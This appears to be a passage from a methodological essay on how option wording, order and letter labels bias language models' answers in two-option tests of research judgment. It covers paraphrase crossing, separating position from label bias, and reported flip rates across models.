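A third option can also act as a cue. Suppose the invented probe also offered "Collect 500 summaries that contain errors made by people, and train the detector on them." If collecting 2,000 would cost little more, this is a worse version of option A, but it isn't clearly worse than sorting the errors. People tend to choose the better version more often when such a decoy is present, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as the attraction effect. In the related compromise effect, adding an extreme option, such as collecting 50,000 summaries, makes an existing option look like a sensible middle course.

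*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests the effect of adding options with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Jev sorted customer requests and news articles into categories. Adding a label similar to the strongest wrong answer took probability away from that answer and moved the odds about 10% toward the right one, whereas an attraction effect would have moved them toward the wrong one. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds, typically by enough to turn an even choice into 55 to 45, though the direction varied.

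When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the top choice on banking questions changed in 15% of cases, against 5% to 6% for other additions. This is a reason to keep the number of options fixed, to avoid comparing scores from two-option and three-option probes, and to avoid putting two paraphrases of one step in the same list. It doesn't settle how decoys affect research choices, because the added labels were similar to an existing option rather than worse versions of it, and each text had a correct category.

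Scoring each option in a separate question removes the influence of the other options, but it can lower accuracy. Jev's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points, while Claude Fable 5's fell by only about two, from 60% to 58%, on the research proposals of Baig and colleagues. Separate scoring works better as a check on a forced choice than as a replacement for it.

### A procedure for wording the options

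The evaluator can remove most cues before the test and measure the effect of those that remain.

1. Rewrite both options to one template, such as an action, the material it uses and the comparison or measurement that follows. Delete promises, praise and hedges.
2. Match the lengths by cutting words that the context already supplies, and avoid padding the shorter option.
3. Give the result to someone who doesn't know which option is the reference. This person checks that each rewrite proposes the same work as its source, then guesses the reference from the wording alone.
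4. Write several paraphrases of each option, using more than one rewriting instruction.
5. Cross the paraphrases, so that every version of one option meets every version of the other, in both orders.
6. Report the average and how far the results spread across wordings.

The invented probe fails the second step because its reference option has 23 words and its distractor has 15. A shorter version of the reference option, "Sort the missed errors by type, and compare them with the errors in the training data", has 16 words and omits no needed information, because the context already mentions the 200 summaries.

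People are needed for the third step because automatic similarity scores miss the cues that matter. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' confident and hedged versions of papers both scored above 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, yet models reviewed them quite differently. Human checkers are also imperfect. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed. Two checkers are therefore better than one, and the evaluator can redo any rewrite that either questions. If the checkers guess the reference correctly well above half the time across many pairs, the wording probably still reveals it.

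For the fourth step, a model can reduce an option to its key points and rewrite it from those. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 6,000 grant abstracts, and on average it barely changed how distinct they were from earlier grants. Some abstracts may still have lost details, so these paraphrases also need the blind check.

Pairing every version of one option with every version of the other matters because how often an option is chosen depends on the wording of both. Three versions of each option make nine combinations, or 18 presentations when each combination is shown in both orders. The invented results below give the share of answers that choose to sort the errors.

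| | Collecting, version 1 | Collecting, version 2 | Collecting, version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, version 1 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Sorting, version 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Sorting, version 3 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

This model chooses sorting more often overall, but an evaluator who used only one wording of each option could have reported a rate from 50% to 80%. Changing the wording of the sorting option shifts the result by 20 points, and changing the wording of the other option shifts it by 10. If the result for each pair of wordings is based on 20 answers, its standard error is about 11 points, so the averages are more reliable than the highest and lowest results.

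With one answer per presentation, a set of 80 pairs requires 1,440 answers per model, compared with 160 when each option has a single wording. The evaluator can randomly draw one version of each option for every pair, compute the score for the whole set, and repeat this many times. The range of scores shows how much the result depends on the wording. The evaluator should also list the pairs for which the majority choice changes with the wording.

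A small spread is convincing only if the test could have detected a large one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this by telling three reviewing models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. The models then favored the native-like versions between 2.2 and 6.8 times as often as the others, so the earlier lack of a preference was not due to rewrites too subtle to notice. An evaluator of research probes could run a similar check by telling a model to prefer confidently worded proposals and confirming that it picks them more often.

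### Does uniform wording remove useful detail?

Templates may remove details that good researchers use to judge proposals. Trehan and Chopra's rewriting prompt replaced named datasets with general descriptions, but an expert may know from the name that the data are free, small or full of errors. Hedges can be informative too, because "this may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this will improve accuracy". Baig and colleagues suspected a similar problem in a side study comparing proposals written by people and by models. They had constrained both to a similar style, and thought the constraints might have limited which ideas could fit and favored the models. The results did not change when they dropped the constraints they suspected, but the raters agreed with one another only about half the time, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect.

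The objection is right about templates that limit every option to one general sentence. A better template gives both options the same fields, such as action, data, cost and comparison, with room for specifics in each. A dataset's name stays if it affects what the team would do or what the work would cost. A hedge stays if it expresses real uncertainty, preferably stated as a fact, such as "two earlier attempts gave mixed results". When only one option's source gives a cost, the evaluator should either find the other cost or omit cost from both options and state in the report that the probe doesn't test judgment about cost.

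Experts can help show whether rewriting the options removed substance. One group of experts chooses between the original options and another between the rewritten ones, while the models answer both versions. If both experts and models pick the reference option less often after the rewrite, it probably removed substance. If only the models do, they were probably relying on cues in the original wording. Experts respond to wording too, so this comparison is not conclusive.

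The evaluator should also confirm that the models can still tell good research from bad. Ji and colleagues found that one reviewing model, OpenReviewer, hardly reacted to style when it had background literature from the field. But it also never scored a sound idea above a flawed or hollow version of it, so its scores were stable because it couldn't tell the ideas apart. To rule this out, an evaluator can add a few pairs in which one option contains a deliberate flaw, such as testing the detector on the same summaries used to train it. If a model catches the flaw in the original wording but misses it in the uniform wording, the template has removed something the model needed.

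## Why models favor certain positions and labels

Even neutrally worded options need an order and labels, and either can change the model's answer. How much they can affect it depends partly on how the evaluator extracts the answer.

### From a choice to a letter

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The quickest way to run the invented probe on medical summaries is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Alternatively, the model can write out a letter, with or without reasoning before it, and a program can find the letter in the text.

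In a next-token reading, anything that makes "A" more probable favors option A, including habits unrelated to research. Such habits have less effect when the model writes out its reasoning first, because a model whose reasoning favors sorting the errors will usually give the letter for that option. The order of the options can still affect the reasoning. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods and concludes that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, are more robust than next-token tests had suggested.

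A simple formula adds these influences together. Let *m* be the pull of the content toward sorting, *p* the pull toward the first option, and *l* the pull toward the letter A. All three are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's. The log-odds of sorting are *m* + *p* + *l* when it is listed first as A, and *m* − *p* − *l* when it is listed second as B. The more probable answer changes with the order whenever *p* + *l* is larger than *m* in absolute value.

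Suppose *p* + *l* is 0.4. If *m* is 2, the model picks sorting 92% of the time in one order and 83% in the other, so its usual answer stays the same. If *m* is 0.2, it picks sorting 65% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, so the same bias reverses its usual answer. Real influences may not simply add together, but changing the order can reverse the usual answer only when the layout's influence outweighs the difference in content.

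### Telling position from label

Two options and two letters allow four arrangements. The table shows how often an invented model picks sorting in each.

| | Sorting listed first | Sorting listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting labeled A | "A. Sort, B. Collect": 65% | "B. Collect, A. Sort": 60% |
| Sorting labeled B | "B. Sort, A. Collect": 50% | "A. Collect, B. Sort": 45% |

An ordinary reversal moves the options under fixed letters, so it uses only the top left and bottom right cells. Either the place or the letter could therefore explain the drop from 65% to 45%, and repeating the same two prompts would not show which. The same problem arose in *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from documents. Its system chose D on 22 of 50 four-option questions, where an even spread would give about 12. D was always the last option, so the team could not tell whether the letter or the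 place caused the extra choices. The team moved the option texts among the fixed letters and took a majority vote, which can correct a bias without identifying its source.

The other two cells make it possible to separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. The effect of position is the left column's average minus the right column's, here 57.5 − 52.5 = 5 points. The effect of the letter is the top row's average minus the bottom row's, 62.5 − 47.5 = 15 points. The two effects always add up to the difference between the two usual arrangements, here 20 points, so an ordinary reversal measures only their sum. It would show no bias in a model that favored the first position and the letter B equally.

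Swapping the labels so that a list begins with B can lower accuracy because the order is unusual. Labels with no familiar order, such as K and T, would make the swap less noticeable. An evaluator can also drop the labels and ask the model to write out its chosen step, which removes any label preference and leaves only the position preference. But this also changes the form of the answer and may change the position preference, as it did for the question-writing models that Tang and colleagues tested.

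Prompts with no meaningful content are also useful. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates a model's preferences by repeatedly giving it such prompts and counting its choices. In the invented probe, the same sentence could appear under both labels. If the letters are shown in both orders, any remaining preference must come from position or label, though the preference may be different when the options have different content.

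Shuffling the options doesn't separate position bias from label bias, because a model that favors the first position also favors it in a shuffled list. Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU with the labels shown or hidden and the order fixed or random. Random order made the model's choices more even, but perhaps only because the correct answers were more evenly spread. Accuracy was 67.6% in the normal format, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% in random order, but fell to 23.8% with both changes. Jeong and colleagues attribute this fall to the loss of shortcuts. Since either change alone lowered accuracy by at most three points, a fault in matching unlabeled answers to shuffled options seems more likely.

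### A preference for certain letters

The best-known evidence for label bias comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to A raised llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the correct answers were at C (74.2%) and worst when they were at D (60.9%), so the models did not all favor the same option.

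One study tested whether the bias came from the options' letters or their positions by changing the letters independently of position. It measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the possible letters of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the normal format and 5.1 when the letters were shuffled. Because shuffling let B label an option anywhere in the list, position cannot explain the remaining bias. Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced the figure to 1.0. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%, so it disturbed the task somewhat.

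Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from a prior over letter tokens, meaning that a model gives some letters extra probability whatever the options contain. They did not rule out position as a cause, and several models, including llama-30B, kept a marked position bias when the letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on some benchmarks, which suggests that the letter and position preferences had been partly canceling each other.

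Nobody has fully explained where the letter prior comes from. Training text in which some letters are correct more often than others may be one cause, but models of different sizes trained on the same data showed no consistent pattern. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly didn't help, and the standard deviation rose to 6.1.

Later work attributes more of the bias to position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* tested lists of up to 640 numbered options. When questions about medical records had 160 possible answers, three open models chose from the first fifth of the list 46% to 81% of the time, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. The preference for early options persisted when the numbering was reversed, so a preference for low numbers could not explain it.

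*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trained a model to give the same answer when options and labels change places, then measured its remaining sensitivity. On JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, 79.0% of its judgments stayed the same when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 95.6% of answers stayed the same when the labels changed. On PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, 62.8% of judgments stayed the same when the labels changed, 66.9% when the order changed and 87.2% when both changed together. The model may have handled the combined change best there because it was trained on that change.

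These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues mostly used short exam answers and read the choice from a single token, while the later tests used long lists or whole responses. Research options resemble whole responses more than short exam answers, so an option's position may matter more than its letter in a research probe, but none of these experiments tested that.

### How reading order enters the computation

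Nearly all current language models use causal attention, so the computation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the original order of the invented probe, the model processes "Collect 2,000 summaries" before it has any information about sorting, then processes the sorting option with access to the collecting option. Reversing the options swaps these roles, so the model's internal representations of both steps change even though their wording doesn't.

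*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces order effects to causal attention and to the position encoding, which marks where each token stands. The model's other operations give the same result wherever a piece of text appears. When Llama 3 8B had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, causal attention generally favored the documents nearest the start of the prompt, while the position encoding favored those nearest the end.

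The team then made two changes to the computation. Each document could draw on all the others, and its assigned position depended on its relevance instead of its place in the prompt. With both changes, the output provably does not depend on document order. When models used this method to judge pairs of reasoning answers, their accuracy usually rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. These results are strong evidence that the two altered parts of the computation make order effects possible, but they don't explain why one model prefers the first option and another the last.

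According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal attention gives early tokens an advantage that builds up from layer to layer, while common position encodings weaken the influence of distant tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for the connections that carry a token's own information past each layer. It predicts that influence often follows a U-shape, with the most influence at the start and end of a text. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch between predicted and measured token influence was about 85% smaller than with simpler versions of the theory.

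An option can have more influence on a model's computation without being chosen more often. *Overwhelmed by Choice* found that, in lists of 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options, but both models chose early options too often. Evaluators therefore can't predict which position a model will favor from its architecture alone and have to measure the preference.

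### Worked examples, model size and reasoning

The prompt can also create a preference for a position or label. Evaluators often put a few sample questions with answers before the real question. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided option C when given no examples and favored it when given five.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight newer models with and without examples in the prompt. They placed every correct answer on MMLU at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions.

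| Model | Direct answer | Five examples | Step by step | Five examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

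With direct answers, the examples widened the gap for three models, especially Qwen3-1.7B, and narrowed it for the other five. Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may have been correct more often than others in the examples, but they warn that enforcing an even spread of letters may worsen the bias in models below a trillion parameters. Comparing prompts with and without examples can't show which feature of the examples matters. For a research probe, the simplest precaution is to leave out worked examples and ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't serve as examples.

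Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The table supports this for the smallest model, but above that size, bias does not consistently fall as models get larger. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger one than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. A new model's large size is therefore not enough reason to assume it is free of the bias.

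Reasoning helped more consistently. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's already small gap. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same instruction hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues also describe models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer as almost immune, based on the DeepSeek models. But GPT-5.2 had its largest English gap, 8.1 points, when it received worked examples with reasoning. On Chinese questions, its gap with step-by-step reasoning was 20.8 points.

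All of these questions have a correct answer, so a model can work it out first and then look for the matching option. Reasoning may help less when no such answer exists. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to make economic choices that depend on preference. It estimated a position parameter for each model, where zero means no bias and the sign gives the direction. Reasoning raised the estimate for three models, including from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimate went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. The models may have used the written reasoning to justify a choice that the order had already suggested.

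Recent models that reason at length show order effects on research questions too. *Tampered ML* (2026) has Claude models choose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. The models often picked the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. A separate model read the explanations they gave for the correct choices in these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of its explanations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 75.7%. In most of these cases, the models could therefore find the flaw, but whether they acted on it depended on the order. Several models were also less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second.

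### When two options are close

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) introduced the idea that uncertainty exposes a model to order effects. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reordered the options for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, and compared accuracy under the most and least favorable orders. GPT-4's accuracy differed by 13.1 percentage points on logic puzzles, where it normally scored 92.3%, and by 53 points on abstract algebra, where it normally scored 57.0%. These ranges exaggerate what an ordinary test would show, because the researchers chose the orders knowing the correct answers.

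Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain between its top choices and their placement favors one of them. One order-sensitive question asked what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and the top choices were "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one choice could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This is suggestive, but the figure would be more informative alongside the rate for questions on which the models' answers stayed the same.

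Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested the link between accuracy and sensitivity to option order in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options of every question so that each option appeared once in every position. Across combinations of model and benchmark, the share of questions on which the answer changed had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model that is right in every order cannot change its answers. But the correlation was still −0.88 among the four-option results where accuracy was too low to limit how often answers could change.

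Individual questions give more direct evidence. Ok and colleagues tested whether the gap between the probabilities of a model's two leading options in the original order predicted that its answer would change when the options were reordered. The median AUC was 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than one whose answer didn't about 85% of the time. The gap also predicted changes among questions that a model got wrong in every order (median AUC 0.76), so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the link.

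In one example, Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off. In the original order, "heat" was option A, and the model chose it. When "heat" moved to B and "electrical" took its place, the model gave "electrical" 56% of the probability and "heat" 44%. It also chose A in the other two rotations. The model leaned somewhat toward the right answer, but its preference for A, or for the first position, was stronger. Ok and colleagues found that such changes occur together with internal uncertainty, but they leave open whether the uncertainty causes them.

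### The preferred place can depend on quality

The small model above uses the same *p* for every question, but Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the favored position can change with the quality of the options. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés and between paint colors for a child's room, with the options sorted into four levels of quality. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poorer. The level at which they switched varied by model. For résumés, GPT-4o-mini favored the first option only at the highest level, while Llama 3 8B did so at the top two.

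With three options, the models again favored the first when all were good. Among weaker options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favored the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color at the second-lowest quality level, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time at the lowest. Llama 3 8B didn't show this pattern, and at one level it split its choices evenly between the first and last colors.

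A model that chooses by position might have no preference, in which case the order only breaks a tie and does little harm, or it might have a weak preference that the order overrides. Yin and colleagues separated these cases by repeating the color choices at temperature 1, where the answers vary. At temperature 0, the models had chosen by position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colors. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a statistically significant preference for one color, which the order had hidden at temperature 0. An evaluator who asks once in each order at temperature 0 would record the same unstable choice whether the model had a weak preference or none.

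These effects are strong partly because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither color consistently won. All three models are also old and small by current standards. Yin and colleagues speculate that models compare each option with an implicit standard, but that doesn't explain the preference for the middle. If the dependence on quality carries over to research options, a model could favor the first of two strong next steps and the second of two weak ones. The two tendencies would cancel in an average over the whole set, so the model would appear to have no position bias even though order decided many of its choices.

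### Why research options are exposed

Research options meet several of these conditions. They are often close in merit, which makes *m* small. The researchers who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than chance before discussing them. To make a test demanding, evaluators also leave out distractors that any competent person would reject, which narrows the differences further. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that judge pairs of responses also show the most position bias when the two are close in quality.

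A model also cannot check its answer to a research judgment question as it reasons. On an algebra question, a model that initially favors A may reach C by calculation. In the invented probe, a model can argue that new data will address the weakness directly, or that sorting the errors takes little effort and will show which data to collect. Both arguments are sound, and no calculation shows whether the model gave one too much weight because its option came first. The gaps on such questions are therefore probably larger than the small ones that Li and colleagues measured on exam questions.

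Order effects may persist in tests of research judgment even as models improve. A stronger model may clearly favor one of two steps that a weaker model rates as equal, but evaluators tend to respond by writing harder pairs. The share of choices that change with option order can then stay the same or rise, even if the model's bias toward a position or label has weakened. Similarly, a model that changes more of its choices than another on the same pairs isn't necessarily more biased, because it may only have a weaker preference between the steps.

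## How much option order changes research choices

Trehan and Chopra measured how option order affects research choices in a pilot with three options and a main test with two. In the pilot, nine models each answered 35 questions three times, for 105 answers per model. The authors' option was A in 57 of the 105 cases, B in 30 and C in 18. A program that always answered A would have scored 54.3%, matching Claude Opus 4.5 and scoring higher than six of the other models.

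Seven of the nine models chose C more often than A or B, and Qwen3 Max chose it 65 times out of 105. The authors' option was seldom at C, so the layout probably made these models look like worse judges of research than they were.

Trehan and Chopra then gave three of the models every question with the authors' option at A, at B and at C. The table shows how often each model picked that option.

| Place of the authors' option | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3 Max |
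|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.7% | 42.9% | 25.7% |
| B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| C | 68.6% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Gap between best and worst, in points | 8.6 | 28.5 | 42.9 |

The three models look equally good when the authors' option is at C. When it is at A, Gemini 3 Flash scores more than twice as high as Qwen3 Max. The three models' average scores across the three positions are 65%, 58% and 49%.

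Each question counts for 2.9 points, so Gemini 3 Flash's gap comes from only three questions and may be chance. Qwen3 Max's gap comes from 15. Yet when the prompt stayed the same, Qwen3 Max was more consistent, giving the same answer all three times on 85.7% of the pilot questions, compared with 74.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. So you can't tell whether a model depends on option order by repeating the same prompt.

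Trehan and Chopra moved to two options to reduce this problem. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) supports the decision. It had an open model answer questions with the options in their original order and again in a shuffled order. The share of questions on which the answer changed, called the flip rate, rose with the number of options because the model became less certain. But over 90% of the flips involved at least one of the few options that the model rated highest when it judged each option separately. Removing weak options therefore still leaves the close choice between the leading ones, where order matters most.

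### Two options and three outcomes

In the main test, eight models saw 80 pairs in both orders. A choice is stable if the model picked the same direction both times. The last column below, calculated from the counts, gives the share of stable choices that went to the authors' direction.

| Model | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice | Authors' share of stable choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
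| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 56% |

These figures need something to compare them with, and three simple ways of answering give very different results.

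| Way of answering | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always pick the first option | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow a fixed preference unrelated to the authors' | about 50% | about 50% | 0% |

If a model ignores the options' content and picks the first option with probability *q*, it picks the authors' direction in both orders with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. All eight models scored well above 25%, so the content affected their choices.

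A model can make the same choice in both orders without agreeing with researchers. For example, a program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet would be unaffected by order and would match the authors on about half of the pairs, without any knowledge of research. Beating 25% is therefore weak evidence of research judgment, and Llama 4 Maverick's 45.0% is below the alphabet program's expected score of about 50%.

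Gemini 3 Pro's stable choices matched the authors' choices on 54 pairs and went against them on 12, which is 82% agreement, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick's stable choices split 36 to 28, which is 56% agreement, with an interval of 44% to 68%. GPT-OSS-120B's interval also includes 50%, so the test doesn't show that either of these two models leans toward the authors' choices. All the intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, but all 80 pairs come from 19 papers.

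GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max all had an alignment rate of 50.0%, but that rate alone doesn't show how differently they chose. GPT-OSS-120B seldom changed its choice when the option order changed, but it often preferred the distractor. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max changed their choices about twice as often, but when their choices were stable, they chose the authors' option more often than GPT-OSS-120B did.

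The authors' share can also mislead when reported alone. If a model made stable choices on only ten easy pairs and got nine of them right, its share would be 90%, even though option order decided its choices on the other 70 pairs. The share should always appear beside the rate of unstable choices.

Counting both orders as separate results would also exaggerate the evidence, because two answers about the same two directions are not independent. Trehan and Chopra's test therefore has 80 observations per model, not 160. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas in which a model judges pairs in both orders, treats the pair as the unit of analysis for the same reason.

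### How much of the instability is noise

The pilot asked each question three times without changing anything, which gives a rough check on how many of the unstable choices are only random variation. When three answers are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs disagree. Claude Opus 4.5 varied on 25.7% of the pilot questions, so pairs of its answers to the same prompt disagreed at least 17% of the time. In the main test, 18.8% of its choices were unstable, only slightly more.

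The same calculation divides the eight models into two groups. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max had about three times as many unstable choices as expected from repetition alone (17.5% against 6% for Gemini 3 Pro). The other five had about as many as expected, or fewer. The comparison is loose, since the pilot used different questions and a third option gives an uncertain model more ways to change its choice, but it suggests that much of the instability in some models has little to do with order.

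Trehan and Chopra's figures on agreement between models suggest something similar. If certain pairs were too close to call, the models should be unstable on the same ones. Averaged over all 28 combinations of two models, both were unstable on 4.8% of the pairs, compared with an expected 3.5% if their unstable choices were unrelated. Stable divergences, where a model prefers the distractor in both orders, overlap far more. Two models shared one on 15.6% of the pairs on average, compared with about 7% if their preferences were unrelated, and at least half of the models had a stable divergence on 24 of the 80 pairs.

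A stable divergence therefore often reflects something that many models respond to, such as a strong distractor or a shared preference for one kind of project. An unstable choice depends more on the individual model or on chance, so removing the pairs on which one model's choices are unstable does not ensure that another model's choices will be stable on the rest.

### Why the human results are not comparable

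Trehan and Chopra's ten human participants gave 95 answers, not counting abstentions, and 58 of them (61.1%) chose the authors' direction. Averaging by pair, over the 23 pairs, gives 61.6%. These rates are close to Gemini 3 Flash's alignment rate but aren't directly comparable with it, because each person saw each pair in only one randomly chosen order, while the models had to give the same answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 50% on the human test and 25% on the models' test.

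Because each person saw the options in only one order, the human rate could correspond to any alignment rate from 22% to 61%. Alignment would be 61% if people's choices never depended on the order, and 22% if everyone who chose a distractor would have picked the authors' direction in the other order.

The comparison is fairer if the models' results are converted to the same measure as people's, the share of single answers that pick the authors' direction. This share equals the alignment rate plus half the rate of unstable choices, because one of the two answers in an unstable pair picks the authors' direction. By this measure, the models range from 55% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, and people fall within that range.

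Even this comparison is rough, because the people answered only a filtered subset of the pairs and could abstain. Treating all 95 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 70% for the human rate, but three participants supplied 55 of those answers, so the true uncertainty is larger. A proper comparison would show people each pair in both orders, with enough time in between for them to forget their first answer.

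### Nearly identical options

In Trehan and Chopra's pairs, the two directions are different projects. *Tampered ML* uses options that are almost the same. The typical experiment design in its 1,858 pairs has about 1,050 words, and the planted flaw changes 2% of the text.

Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in about 66% of single presentations, but it did so in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. It picked the flawed design in both orders on 11%. On the other 46% or so, its choice differed between the two orders, so order or chance decided the result. Most of its failures were therefore not consistent mistakes about research methods.

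When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order that listed the sound design first. Always listing the sound design first would therefore have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score. The score would have been 89% if every question it got right in only one order had fit this pattern.

Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 chose the sound design in 86% to 88% of single presentations and in both orders on 78% to 79% of the pairs. This implies that their choice changed with the order on 14% to 20% of pairs. Order still matters for the strongest models in this test, but far less than for Claude Opus 4.6.

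The 46% comes from a benchmark that excludes pairs a group of models had solved in both orders. This leaves a larger proportion of pairs on which models are unstable, so the 46% is not an estimate for research choices in general. Claude Opus 4.5 was unstable on only 18.8% of Trehan and Chopra's pairs. The two tests use different models and questions, but we would expect this difference if a fixed pull toward one position changes more choices when the options are closer.

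### Shifts in probability

Baig and colleagues had models report probabilities instead of letters, so they could detect shifts too small to change the choice. They also repeated the question in the same order to measure ordinary variation. Qwen3.7-Max had the largest order effect, an average shift of 25 percentage points over the whole set, so the shift must have been larger on some pairs. The table gives results for nine of the 19 models.

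| Model | Accuracy | Average shift when reversed | Average shift when asked again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 25 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 17 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 | 19 |

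For Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reversing the order of the proposals changed the probabilities no more than asking again in the same order did. Claude Opus 4.6's probabilities shifted as much on average as Claude Haiku 4.5's when the order was reversed, but they hardly varied when it stayed the same, so most of the shift came from the order.

Subtracting one column from the other understates the effect of order, because random changes sometimes cancel it. If the changes due to order and the random changes are independent and roughly normal around zero, the squares of their typical sizes add. For Qwen3.7-Max, the part due to order is then about √(25² − 16²), or 19 points, instead of the 9 from subtraction.

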